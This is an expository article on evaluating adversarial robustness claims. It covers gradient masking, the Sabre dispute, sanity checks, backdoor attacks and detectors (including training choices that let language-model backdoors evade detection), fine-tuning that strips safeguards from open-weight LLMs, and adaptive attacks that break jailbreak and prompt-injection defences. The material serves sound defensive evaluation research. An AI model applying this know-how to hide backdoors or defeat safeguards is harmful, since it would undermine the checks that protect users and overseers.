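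$$R\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in A}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta_i^a)=y_i]\;\le\;\min_{a\in A}R_a$$

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 photographs correctly, and two attacks each fool it on 400 of them, with 200 photographs in common. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. Together they fool the model on 600 photographs, so its true robust accuracy is at most 40%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends this method of counting an input as robust only if every attack fails on it.

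A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no permitted change fools the model on a given image. If researchers can prove this for 30% of the test images, and the model still classifies 40% correctly under their attacks, its true robust accuracy is between 30% and 40%. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are possible. In 2019, however, the available methods mostly worked for networks built with the proof in mind, and the best unproven defences appeared far more robust. A proof also covers only the images researchers applied it to.

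Random testing is a poor substitute for an attack. If a model fails on one input in a billion, testing a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

Successful attacks need checking too. The re-evaluation with the oversized pixel changes has since appeared in corrected form. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that their first attack ran in stages and measured each stage's changes from the previous stage's output, so the limit of 8/255 started afresh each time. They report that the changes reached ten times the limit, not twenty. One of their corrected attacks saves the altered images to disk, and a separate script tests them against the original defence and data. Such a script can catch an oversized change however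 the attack computed it.

### How AttackBench compares attack code

Researchers often take their attacks from public libraries, and the choice of library can change the result. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of about twenty gradient-based attacks, drawn from six libraries and the inventors' own code. They counted an attack separately for each measure it can use for the size of the change to an input: the number of values changed ($\ell_0$), the sum of the changes ($\ell_1$), their straight-line distance ($\ell_2$) or the largest single change ($\ell_\infty$), which is the measure behind limits such as 8/255.

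Cinà and colleagues ran the attacks on nine image classifiers. Five used CIFAR-10. One of these had no defence, and the other four each had a different one, including one that obscures its gradients. The remaining four classifiers used ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and three had undergone adversarial training. The researchers ran all 102 implementations on the CIFAR-10 models but only 35 on the ImageNet models, because they dropped some that had done badly on CIFAR-10.

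AttackBench limits every attack to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the model's output, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. Limiting the number of steps instead would have been unfair, because some attacks use several passes per step. A wrapper around the model counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but makes no further progress.

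The wrapper also keeps the smallest successful change that the attack found at any step. This avoids a fault documented by Pintor and colleagues in 2022, where some attack code returns the change from its last step even if an earlier one was better.

A success rate at a single limit can hide an attack's failures at other limits. Cinà and colleagues therefore plotted robust accuracy against the size of the permitted change for each attack and model. They also built a reference curve from the smallest successful change that any of the attacks had found for each image. Write $\rho$ for the model's clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ for the size at which the reference curve reaches zero, and $S_a$ and $S_*$ for the areas under the attack's curve and the reference curve up to that size. The optimality score of attack $a$ on that model is

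$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-S_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-S_*}$$

An attack scores 0% if it never succeeds, because accuracy stays at $\rho$, and 100% if it matches the reference on every image. Suppose a model has 90% clean accuracy, the reference curve averages 45% between zero and $\varepsilon_0$, and the attack's curve averages 63%. The score is $(90-63)/(90-45)$, or 60%. An attack's overall score on a dataset is the average of its scores over the models for that dataset.

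With the $\ell_\infty$ measure on CIFAR-10, the best attack scored 97.6%, while the single-step FGSM scored 62.9%. No attack reached 100% on either dataset, so even the best ones missed changes that others found. The most surprising results came from different versions of the same attack. Libraries including AdvLib and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) offer APGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs.

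| Dataset and measure | Inventors' code | AdvLib | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_1$ | 90.9% | About the same | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 97.5% | About the same | 77.5% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ | 36.2% | 95.9% | Not given |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 39.1% | 97% | Not given |

These percentages are optimality scores, not robust accuracies. According to Cinà and colleagues, the drop from 90.9% to 26% comes from a default setting. ART starts the attack from five random points, while the other two versions start from one. Restarts normally make an attack stronger, but here they used up the budget of passes. APGD works with a fixed perturbation limit, so AttackBench runs it up to ten times to search for the smallest limit at which it succeeds, which leaves about 200 passes per run. With five restarts, a run that fails can use several times as many, and the search ends before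 it reaches the small limits.

An evaluator who tests at one limit and has plenty of computing time would probably lose much less by using ART than the score suggests. Restarts may not explain the whole gap either. The version that scored 90.9% adapts APGD to the $\ell_1$ measure, and Cinà and colleagues list it separately from the general attack.

On ImageNet, the inventors' own code did far worse than AdvLib's. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two used different loss functions by default, but did not test whether this caused the gap. A researcher measuring robustness therefore wants whichever version of the attack finds the most adversarial examples, and needs the original only to reproduce a published number. This differs from re-implementing a defence, where the aim is to reproduce the original method, faults included.

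Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors that made some attacks crash. Silent failures are more dangerous because nothing alerts the user. The Foolbox library's version of an attack called BB may be an example. It succeeded on only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images even with no limit on the size of the change, when any working attack should eventually succeed on all of them. The limit on passes may have stopped it too early.

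*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a short summary of the benchmark, advises practitioners to audit attack code before relying on it. The optimality score can help them choose an attack, but it only compares attacks with one another. If a defence misleads every gradient-based attack in the same way, the reference curve is also too high, and a weak attack can score close to 100%.

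### Gradient masking

A defence can make its gradient useless to an attacker without removing the weakness the attacker is looking for. Researchers call this gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues count it among the most common reasons a defence appears to work and later turns out not to.

Suppose, as a simple example, that a defence rounds every pixel value to one decimal place before the network classifies the image. Pixels of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5. Because a tiny change has no effect on the output, the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. But an attacker who may change the pixel by 8/255, about 0.031, can raise it from 0.52 to 0.551, which the defence rounds to 0.6. The network then receives a change of 0.1, more than three times what the attacker was allowed to make.

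Gradients can also vanish when a network's output is so confident that the computer rounds the remaining error to zero. If a defence adds random noise, the gradient can change direction on every pass.

For a step such as rounding, attackers can use a standard remedy, BPDA, which runs the real step when computing the output but typically computes the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. For random noise, the standard remedy is to average the gradient over many passes. Attackers can also compute adversarial examples on a similar model with a usable gradient and try them on the defended one.

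Zhang and colleagues needed most of these remedies. The defence they attacked makes noisy copies of each image at several resolutions and collects predictions from several layers of the network. It combines the predictions by adjusting and sorting the scores for each class and keeping the third highest. Zhang and colleagues trained the defence on CIFAR-10 using its inventors' code, then strengthened the attack in stages, keeping the perturbation limit at 8/255.

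| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers' scores, with the results transferred to the defence | 32.6% |
| As above, with gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% |
| As above, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

The defence is the same in every row, and only the upper bound changes. The figures come from 100 test images, so sampling error is around three to five percentage points, far too small to explain a fall of 50 points.

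As another kind of evidence, the inventors had started from a blank image and let an attack change it without limit towards "cat". The result had cat-like features. Robust models often behave this way, and the attack's success suggested that the gradient was usable. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that some of the changes looked meaningful, but the low accuracy in the last row shows that a model can behave this way and still have very little robustness.

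### Sabre and its four releases

Sabre, the defence whose code changed after publication, first showed gradient masking because of its evaluation code. Diallo and Patras presented Sabre at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. It filters noise out of each input before a network classifies it, and they reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini first objected to several figures in their paper that readers could tell were wrong without running any code.

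One figure was an accuracy of 92.66% when the attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of that size can turn any image into the same plain grey, so the model can only guess. Diallo and Patras accepted the theory but replied that it "does not guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations". The attacks' failure to find them may explain the figure, but an attacker can turn an image grey without searching, so 92.66% cannot be the model's robust accuracy.

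Sabre's accuracy also seemed to rise under attack. On a dataset of spoken commands, it was 83.57% without an attack, 91.21% under FGSM and 95.68% under PGD with 20 steps. Diallo and Patras explained that Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise, and that ordinary recordings contain some noise too. Even if that is correct, an attacker can leave the recording unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 83.57%.

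In some results, 100 steps of PGD did less damage than one step of FGSM. The reply was that iterative attacks would do better only if they stopped changing inputs that the model already misclassified. This is a fault in the attack, which loses successes it has already found. Code that keeps the best change found so far, as AttackBench does, avoids the fault.

Carlini gave GPT-4 parts of the paper and the checklist from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and the model identified the first two anomalies. Diallo and Patras objected that generative models should not judge research papers. But Carlini had checked both answers himself, and the arithmetic is correct regardless of who found the anomalies.

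The cause was in the released evaluation code, which wrapped Sabre's filter in BPDA even though Diallo and Patras had designed the filter so that an attacker could compute its gradient. The attack therefore used a worse substitute for the filter's real gradient. They explained that BPDA ensured a gradient whatever the technical details of the implementation. Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line. Accuracy on MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 0.3, fell below 5%, and then to 0% when he raised the number of attack steps from 7 to 100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, also fell to 0%.

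Diallo and Patras acknowledged the result and released a second version, which rounded the pixels before filtering them. They said the rounding had always been part of Sabre and that the paper had left it out as an unimportant detail. The new code approximated rounding with a function that has a gradient, but a bug made the gradient point the wrong way almost everywhere, so attacks moved away from the adversarial examples. Carlini applied BPDA to the rounding step, where it was useful. The attack then succeeded every time on CIFAR-10, although he had to train the model himself because Diallo and Patras had not supplied one.

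On MNIST, where the code rounded every pixel to 0 or 1, the attack succeeded 21% of the time. Earlier researchers had reported 13% for this kind of rounding alone, so the remaining protection probably came from the rounding. When Carlini rounded to one decimal place instead, the attack succeeded on every image.

The third release, in late May 2024, included a trained CIFAR-10 model that appeared to keep 90% accuracy under attack. Its filter rounded values to eight levels, which made the gradient exactly zero. Carlini ignored the rounding while computing the attack, restored it for the final test and again reduced accuracy to 0%.

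In June a fourth release removed all rounding. According to Carlini, Diallo and Patras had repeatedly called rounding a necessary part of Sabre, but now said that the version without it matched the paper's experiments. The standard PGD attack raised this version's accuracy to 100%, while the paper reported 93%. When Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's steps, accuracy fell to 4%, less than half of what guessing would achieve. He could not explain why the gradient pointed backwards.

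Carlini quotes the reply to his first criticisms word for word but paraphrases the later exchanges, so only his side of the dispute over the releases is on record in full. The evidence for the first break is still strong, because he used Sabre's own evaluation code and a successful attack doesn't depend on anyone's account of it. The fourth break is less certain, because Diallo and Patras did not check the adversarial examples Carlini sent them.

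Sabre's comparison with older work also used a weak baseline. Diallo and Patras reported that PGD adversarial training kept about 30% accuracy on MNIST with changes of up to 0.3, whereas the accepted figure is about 90%. When challenged, they said they had trained the baseline against 7-step PGD rather than the usual 40-step version, but they cited no run showing that this accounts for a loss of some 60 points.

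### Sanity checks and what they detect

Five years earlier, Carlini and colleagues had published checks that would have caught most of these faults. Each check relies on a relationship that must hold, or nearly always holds, if the attack works.

| Check | Result to expect | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | Success rate stays about the same | The attack had not finished |
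| Compare a repeated attack with a single-step one | The repeated attack does at least as well | Wrong step size, a bug or gradient masking |
| Raise the limit on changes | Success never falls, and accuracy ends at chance or below | The attack is not searching properly |
| Run an attack that uses no gradients | It finds almost nothing new | Gradient masking |
| Try random noise within the limit | It finds nothing new | Any other attack used is too weak |
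| Switch off the defence's randomness | The attack succeeds more often | The attack fails for some other reason |
| Plant a weakness | The attack finds it | The attack is too weak for this model |

The number of steps an attack needs varies widely. According to Carlini and colleagues, a gradient attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255 generally converges within 100 to 1,000 steps, but one defence took a million. If accuracy is still falling when the attack stops, the reported figure depends on how many steps the evaluator chose to run. Few real attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000, so a low step limit is hard to justify as part of a threat model.

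With ten equally common classes, no classifier can do better than 10% once every pixel may move by 0.5, because the attack can then turn every image the same grey. Researchers can detect a faulty attack by extending the plot of accuracy against permitted change until accuracy reaches zero. If the curve flattens out above chance, the attack is at fault, whatever the defence.

Gradient-free attacks use the model's scores to estimate a useful direction in which to change the image, or use only its predicted labels. They should do worse than gradient attacks because they use less information. Researchers should compare the two on each image, because a gradient attack can succeed more often overall and still fail on many images where the gradient-free attack succeeds.

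Diallo and Patras did not run gradient-free attacks on Sabre, arguing that their threat model covered only attackers who use gradients. Carlini replied that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it. He is right, because choosing a less informative method requires no extra knowledge and no larger changes to the input. But as of 2019, gradient-free attacks did badly against models that use randomness, so their failure against such models was weak evidence of robustness.

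The planted-weakness test checks whether an attack can find adversarial examples that are known to exist. Zimmermann and colleagues proposed it in 2022, and Zhang and colleagues describe how it works. The evaluator resets the defended network's last layer, then retrains that layer so that every test image has an adversarial example within the perturbation limit. These examples must be hard to find by random search, or the test would be trivial. The evaluator then runs the original attack on the modified network, and each failure means the attack missed an existing example. When Zhang and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluation of the multi-resolution defence, the attack succeeded on only 60% of images. The defence's inventors could have run this test before publication, without designing a stronger attack.

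Carlini and colleagues recommend similar tests for any new attack, such as running it on defences that others have already broken. They also suggest removing the parts of a defence that are supposed to provide security and attacking the rest. If the attack still fails, some other component is interfering with it.

### Why passing every check does not prove robustness

Each check can expose certain faults, but none can show that no faults remain. With the defence that rounds pixels, the gradient is zero from the first step, so a PGD attack makes no progress with either 100 or 200 steps. The attack passes the doubling test because the result doesn't change. A gradient-free attack would reveal this problem, but a defence that combined rounding with randomness might defeat that check too.

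The planted weakness also differs from natural ones because the evaluator creates it by retraining the last layer. An attack that finds it may still miss a weakness that arises deeper in the network, so the test is most informative when the attack fails.

Carlini and colleagues compiled their checklist from faults they knew about, and call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect some useless defences to pass every item, but some of the strongest defences of the time, including that of Madry and colleagues, did not satisfy all of them. A missing check is a reason to ask questions, while a failed check usually means the reported robust accuracy is too high.

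More convincing evidence comes from people who try hard to break a particular defence and fail, especially if they did not invent it. Such attempts were rare in 2019, when Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

### Repeated attacks on language-model safeguards

An attack can also give different results on different runs, so a single run may miss a weakness that another would find. This matters for open-weight language models, which anyone can train further because their weights are public. Such training can remove a model's safeguards, and several teams have proposed safeguards designed to survive it.

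Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested two of these proposals in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the models the inventors had released and only the kind of attack each safeguard was meant to withstand. They first repeated some of the original attacks five times with different random seeds. The published results fell within the range of the repeats, so the inventors had not misreported what they measured. But in several settings the most successful repeat brought the model close to its unprotected state.

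Small changes in implementation had similar effects. The same attack became more reliable when Qi and colleagues ran it with different training software, and slight changes to the training settings also helped it. Changing the prompt format alone showed that an early version of one safeguard had left more of the unwanted knowledge in the model than the original test indicated. The fault in that case lay in the test, which measured the outcome too narrowly, and not in the attack.

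Seeds need different treatment here from seeds in the training of a defence. When researchers train a defence several times, the average and spread describe what a user can expect. An attacker who holds the weights can run an attack repeatedly and keep the best result. If one run succeeds with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

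If each attack run succeeds with probability $p=0.3$, the chance that at least one of five independent runs succeeds is about 83%. A single run would fail 70% of the time, and that failure could easily lead researchers to call the safeguard durable. They should therefore report the most successful run along with the average and the number of runs. They should also remeasure the outcome of the most successful run, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck.

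The instability also occurs without a deliberate attack. Further training, or *fine-tuning*, can weaken safeguards even when the data contain nothing harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the measured loss of safety varies with the random seed, the length of training and the randomness of the model's answers. *TamperTest*, a newer framework for comparing safeguards, tracks the model's behaviour throughout an attack instead of testing it only before and after, so evaluators can see how quickly the protection fails as well as how much remains at the end.

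## Which attacks a robustness claim covers

Even a flawless attack mainly shows whether a defence resists that attack. When researchers report that a defence survived twenty attacks, they usually want readers to expect it to survive others too. A standard calculation would support this only if the attacks had been drawn at random, and nobody draws attacks that way. If the twenty had been a random sample of all the attacks the defence will ever face, one could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 14% of all those attacks would succeed. Researchers can reason this way about test photographs, because these usually come from the same source as the photographs they stand for.

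The designers of a defence know the published attacks while building it and can adjust it until those attacks fail. Attackers later study the finished defence and choose whatever works best against it. For both reasons, future attacks are more dangerous than the tested ones.

### Three claims and the evidence each needs

A sentence such as "the defence is robust to backdoors" can express claims of very different strength.

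| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The defence resists the listed attacks | Pruning stops five published attacks at their published settings | Correct runs of each attack against the defended model |
| The defence resists a family of attacks | Pruning stops every small patch, whatever its colour, size or position | Tests across everything that varies within the family, including variants that nobody used during design, and a reason to expect the same result for the rest |
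| The defence resists every attacker within a threat model | No attacker who alters up to 5% of the training data can plant a working backdoor | A proof or, failing that, unsuccessful attempts by capable people who know how the defence works |

Testing a defence against a list of attacks can fully establish only that it resists those attacks. Many papers run such tests but word the conclusion as if it covered every attack the threat model allows.

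Every threat model must specify what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, but must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and attackers must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each input meets both conditions, but a fixed vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

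The threat model also limits what counts as breaking a defence. If the robustness claim covers only input changes up to a certain Euclidean distance, an attack that uses larger changes does not refute it. The attack may still show that the defence has little practical use.

### Worst case and average

Three attacks, run separately on 100 photographs that a defended model classifies correctly, might leave robust accuracy at 60%, 55% and 50%, an average of 55%. If an attacker may try all three on each photograph, robust accuracy depends on which photographs each attack succeeds on.

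| Overlap between the attacks | Photographs that survive all three |
|---|---|
| The strongest attack fools every photograph that the others fool | 50 |
| Success under one attack is unrelated to success under another | 16 or 17 |
| The attacks overlap as little as possible | 0 |

The last row is possible because the attacks fool 40, 45 and 50 photographs, or 135 in total, which is more than enough to cover all 100. For $k$ attacks with robust accuracies $R_1,\dots,R_k$, measured on photographs that the model classifies correctly without an attack, the combined robust accuracy $R_{\text{all}}$ satisfies

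$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{j=1}^{k}R_j-(k-1)\Big)\ \le\ R_{\text{all}}\ \le\ \min_j R_j$$

The reported average of 55% is above this whole range, which supports Carlini's objection to averages in the DeepSec dispute. For defences that face several types of change, such as rotations and small changes to every pixel, *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) recommends measuring the error against an attacker who picks the worst type for each input.

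Even that measure can overstate robustness, because an attacker who may use several types of change can search over all of them in a single attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes a version of PGD that does this, and argues that it may be stronger than the best of the separate attacks.

The overlap also explains why a long list of similar attacks adds little. A new attack lowers $R_{\text{all}}$ only if it fools photographs that survived all the earlier ones. Nine more versions of the strongest attack, with other step sizes, might each fool 50 photographs, including 49 that the original version also fooled, so together they would add at most nine. An unrelated attack might fool only 20 photographs but add 15 that had survived all the others. Researchers can show how much each attack contributes by publishing results for each photograph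 along with the totals.

### How backdoor attacks differ

Backdoor attacks vary in more ways than adversarial examples within a fixed limit, which at least share a measure of size. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), sorts backdoor attacks along several dimensions, most of which appear in the table below. The second column describes the white square from the running example.

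| Dimension | White square | Alternative | Assumption that the alternative breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Changed to "aeroplane" | Kept, because the attacker alters only photographs of aeroplanes | Poisoned photographs have wrong labels |
| Trigger | The same for every photograph | Computed separately for each photograph | There is one reusable pattern to find |
| Appearance | A small patch | A faint overlay, a colour filter or a slight warp | The trigger is small and in one place |
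| Source and target | Any class becomes "aeroplane" | Only cats become "aeroplane", or each class has its own target | The trigger works on any photograph and leads to one class |
| Where the attacker intervenes | Pixels of the training data | Internal features, or the weights of the finished network | The training data show visible traces |
| Poisoning rate | 5% | 0.5% | Poisoned photographs form a noticeable group |

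Even with two options each, these six dimensions allow 64 combinations. Five attacks that each paste a different fixed patch and change the label may all belong to the same combination. According to Abbasi and colleagues, many older defences that clean the training data or reconstruct the trigger work well against reusable patches but struggle with triggers that depend on the input and with backdoors planted directly in the weights. In some attacks on the weights, changing a single bit in memory is enough to activate the backdoor, so inspecting the training data would find nothing.

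### Fourteen attacks against twelve defences

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured how much this variety matters. They are a different team from the one that broke the multi-resolution defence. They tested 14 attacks and 12 defences, most of them published between 2017 and 2023, on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of traffic signs. Every defence in their main comparison failed against at least one attack, although all of them worked against BadNets, an early attack that pastes a patch much like the white square.

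The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for four defences that modify the network after training. One of them, fine-pruning, is the pruning method from the running example.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | NAD | ANP | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a pasted patch | 100% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Instagram, a photo filter | 99.9% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| SIG, a faint striped overlay | 99.7% | 79.1% | 96.5% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
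| LIRA, near-invisible noise | 100% | 60.4% | 100% | 21.7% | 2.0% |
| Reflection, a blended reflection | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 94.3% | 27.0% |
| Composite, a mix of ordinary features | 94.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% | 94.9% | 52.4% |

Five of the 14 attacks use patches. A study that tested fine-pruning against only those five would have reported an average attack success rate of about 1.8%. Over all 14, the average is about 25%, and the most successful attack reaches 99.9%.

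Zhang, Cheng and colleagues explain the failures with two properties of the backdoored network. Orthogonality is the angle between two gradients with respect to the network's weights. The gradient $g_b$ comes from inputs with the trigger and $g_c$ from clean inputs:

$$\text{orthogonality}=\arccos\left(\frac{g_b\cdot g_c}{\|g_b\|\,\|g_c\|}\right)$$

An angle near 90° means the network can learn the backdoor and the ordinary task with little interference. This helps the backdoor survive training, but it also keeps the backdoor separate from the rest of the network, so a defender can remove it without much damage. Linearity measures how closely the response of the backdoor's neurons to small changes in their input follows a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. High linearity makes the trigger easier to reconstruct. BadNets scores 79° and 0.99. The composite attack, whose trigger combines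 features that also occur in ordinary photographs, scores 43° and 0.68 and defeats nearly every defence.

These two extremes fit the explanation, but the attacks between them often don't. Reflection (61° and 0.88) and the photo filter (62° and 0.82) have nearly the same scores, yet fine-pruning removes the filter's backdoor and leaves Reflection's intact. LIRA scores 73° and a perfect 1.00, and NAD has no effect on it. The two properties probably partly explain why defences fail, but they are not a sound basis for predicting results for an untested attack.

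Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also varied one dimension of the attack at a time. Changing the poisoning rate between 1%, 10% and 50% made little difference to the four defences they tested this way. Restricting the trigger to one source class mattered more. With one pair of classes, a patch attack still succeeded 50% of the time after fine-pruning and 43% after NAD, although both defences easily handled the ordinary patch. With two other pairs, it succeeded between 7% and 12% of the time. A defence that stops the original attack may therefore fail when the attacker changes only which photographs the trigger affects.

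### How intensively the attacker trains the backdoor

How an attacker trains the network can matter as much as the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) studied three detectors that scan a finished language model for backdoors. Two, PICCOLO and DBS, try to reconstruct the trigger. The third, Meta Classifier, learns to tell backdoored models from clean ones using statistics of their weights. On a standard benchmark, the three caught 69% to 81% of backdoored models.

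Benchmarks usually build backdoored models with ordinary training settings, which produce an effective backdoor efficiently. An attacker trains the model only once and may accept a longer or less efficient run to avoid detection. Yan and colleagues therefore compared moderate training with two alternatives. Conservative training used less poisoned data and a lower learning rate, and it stopped as soon as the backdoor worked 70% of the time. Aggressive training used a higher learning rate and continued for 200 passes over the data.

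The tests covered two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors, giving 18 comparisons. Conservative and aggressive training both made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of them. In the most extreme case, on a hate-speech dataset, Meta Classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

The detectors failed for different reasons. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger activates the backdoor, so nothing guides a search towards it, even from nearby. After conservative training, the search can find the trigger, but the model responds too weakly for the detector to flag a backdoor. In one case that Yan and colleagues examined, the model's error at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. Meta Classifier failed on aggressively trained models because their weights differed greatly from those of the models it was trained on.

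Yan and colleagues point out that they studied only one language model, RoBERTa-base, which is small by current standards, and only attacks on classification. PICCOLO also detected almost none of the moderately trained models on one of the datasets, so its results there had little room to get worse. The results may not hold for larger models, but they show that a benchmark with nearly 200 different triggers can still have a gap in coverage, because its designers varied the training settings much less than the triggers.

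### Fixed and adaptive attacks on image classifiers

Testing against more fixed attacks reduces such gaps, but an attacker can still look for attacks that the tests leave out. In an adaptive evaluation, the evaluator imitates this attacker by studying the defence, asking why existing attacks might fail against it, and designing an attack based on the answer.

By 2020 most researchers accepted that they should test defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimated that the share of new defences tested this way had risen from almost zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. They then examined 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all the original papers included an adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of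 every defence using only well-known techniques.

Many of the original evaluators had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence, so it was a fixed attack against the new one. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust. The defence that rounds pixels is an example.

A small fault in an adaptive attack can make a defence look more robust than it is. One defence used a separate detector for each class to reject suspicious images, and its inventors had tested it so carefully that Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to hold. But their adaptive attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes, although fooling one was enough. Attacks aimed at one class at a time reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in another. Tramèr and colleagues stopped there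 because doubling the steps and adding restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, and they saw no reason to suspect gradient masking in such a simple design. The figures of 11% and 37% are still only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

### Adaptive tests of language-model defences

The same problem recurred with language models. Their defences mostly address jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce content that its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, text from a third party, such as an email that the model reads, makes it act against the user's wishes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 such defences. These add instructions to the prompt, train the model on known attacks, filter its inputs or outputs, or rely on information hidden from the attacker.

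Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and 71% of the time against the most resistant filter. Nasr and colleagues also ran a benchmark's fixed attacks on two defences that change only the prompt, and measured success rates as low as 1%. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on the same benchmark. Since the defences and tasks were the same, the difference came from the attack.

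Fixed collections of attack prompts are misleading tests of a defence because they are small and consist largely of prompts that worked against older models. Designers also use such prompts to build their defences, sometimes as training data, so a low attack success rate on similar prompts may only mean that the defence has learned to recognise them. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

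Attackers don't always need to know a defence in detail to break it. Against one defence that depends on a hidden test prompt, an adaptive attack succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the design and 95% with full knowledge. Keeping the design secret would have made that defence look better in an evaluation without making it secure.

These results cannot be used to rank the 12 defences, because each has its own benchmark and Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack seemed most promising against it. They also accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. A developer can honestly claim that a filter stops common, published prompts, provided the claim is explicitly limited to those prompts.

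### Privacy defences under a fixed attack

The same difficulty arises in privacy research. In a model-inversion attack, the attacker tries to use a trained face classifier to reconstruct recognisable faces of the people in its training data. Evaluators often run one standard attack, PPA, with the settings from its original publication, even when the defence changes the gradients that PPA follows.

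Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, made two simple changes to PPA, replacing its loss function and raising its learning rate tenfold. Leakage here means the share of reconstructions that an independent classifier identifies as the right person. The figures below are for one architecture on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. The last column gives the highest result from the standard attack and two adapted versions.

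| Model | Clean accuracy | Leakage, standard attack | Leakage, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| NegLS | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% |

Across 13 models and two datasets with this architecture, the adapted attacks increased leakage in 25 of 26 cases. On FaceScrub, leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59 for every model except one, which Smith and colleagues included as a research tool rather than a practical defence. The results varied by dataset. On CelebA, another face dataset, leakage from NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

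The undefended model also leaked more under the adapted attacks, so a fair comparison has to use the stronger attack on both the defended and undefended models. NegLS reduces leakage by 71.8 percentage points under the standard attack and by 27.7 points under the strongest. It still offers some protection, but much less than the original evaluation suggested. Smith and colleagues applied the same changes to every model, so an attack tailored to one defence might reveal more leakage.

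The leakage measurements were also uncertain. When Smith and colleagues scored the same reconstructions with a different classifier, measured leakage from one adversarially trained model rose from 43.0% to 90.1%, while that from the undefended model fell from 82.3% to 46.3%. Neither classifier measures the true leakage, so a privacy claim can depend on the classifier used for scoring as well as on the attack.

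### Objections to adaptive evaluation

Adaptive attacks take a lot of computation, and designing a new one also takes expert time. A small research group may not have enough of either. According to Nasr and colleagues, a widely used automated attack on language models takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one short piece of text.

The result also depends on the evaluator's skill. On a selection of tasks and defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a competition collectively succeeded in every case. The 100% reflects the best of many attempts, not a typical person's ability. A lone researcher's failure to break a defence is therefore rather weak evidence that the defence is robust.

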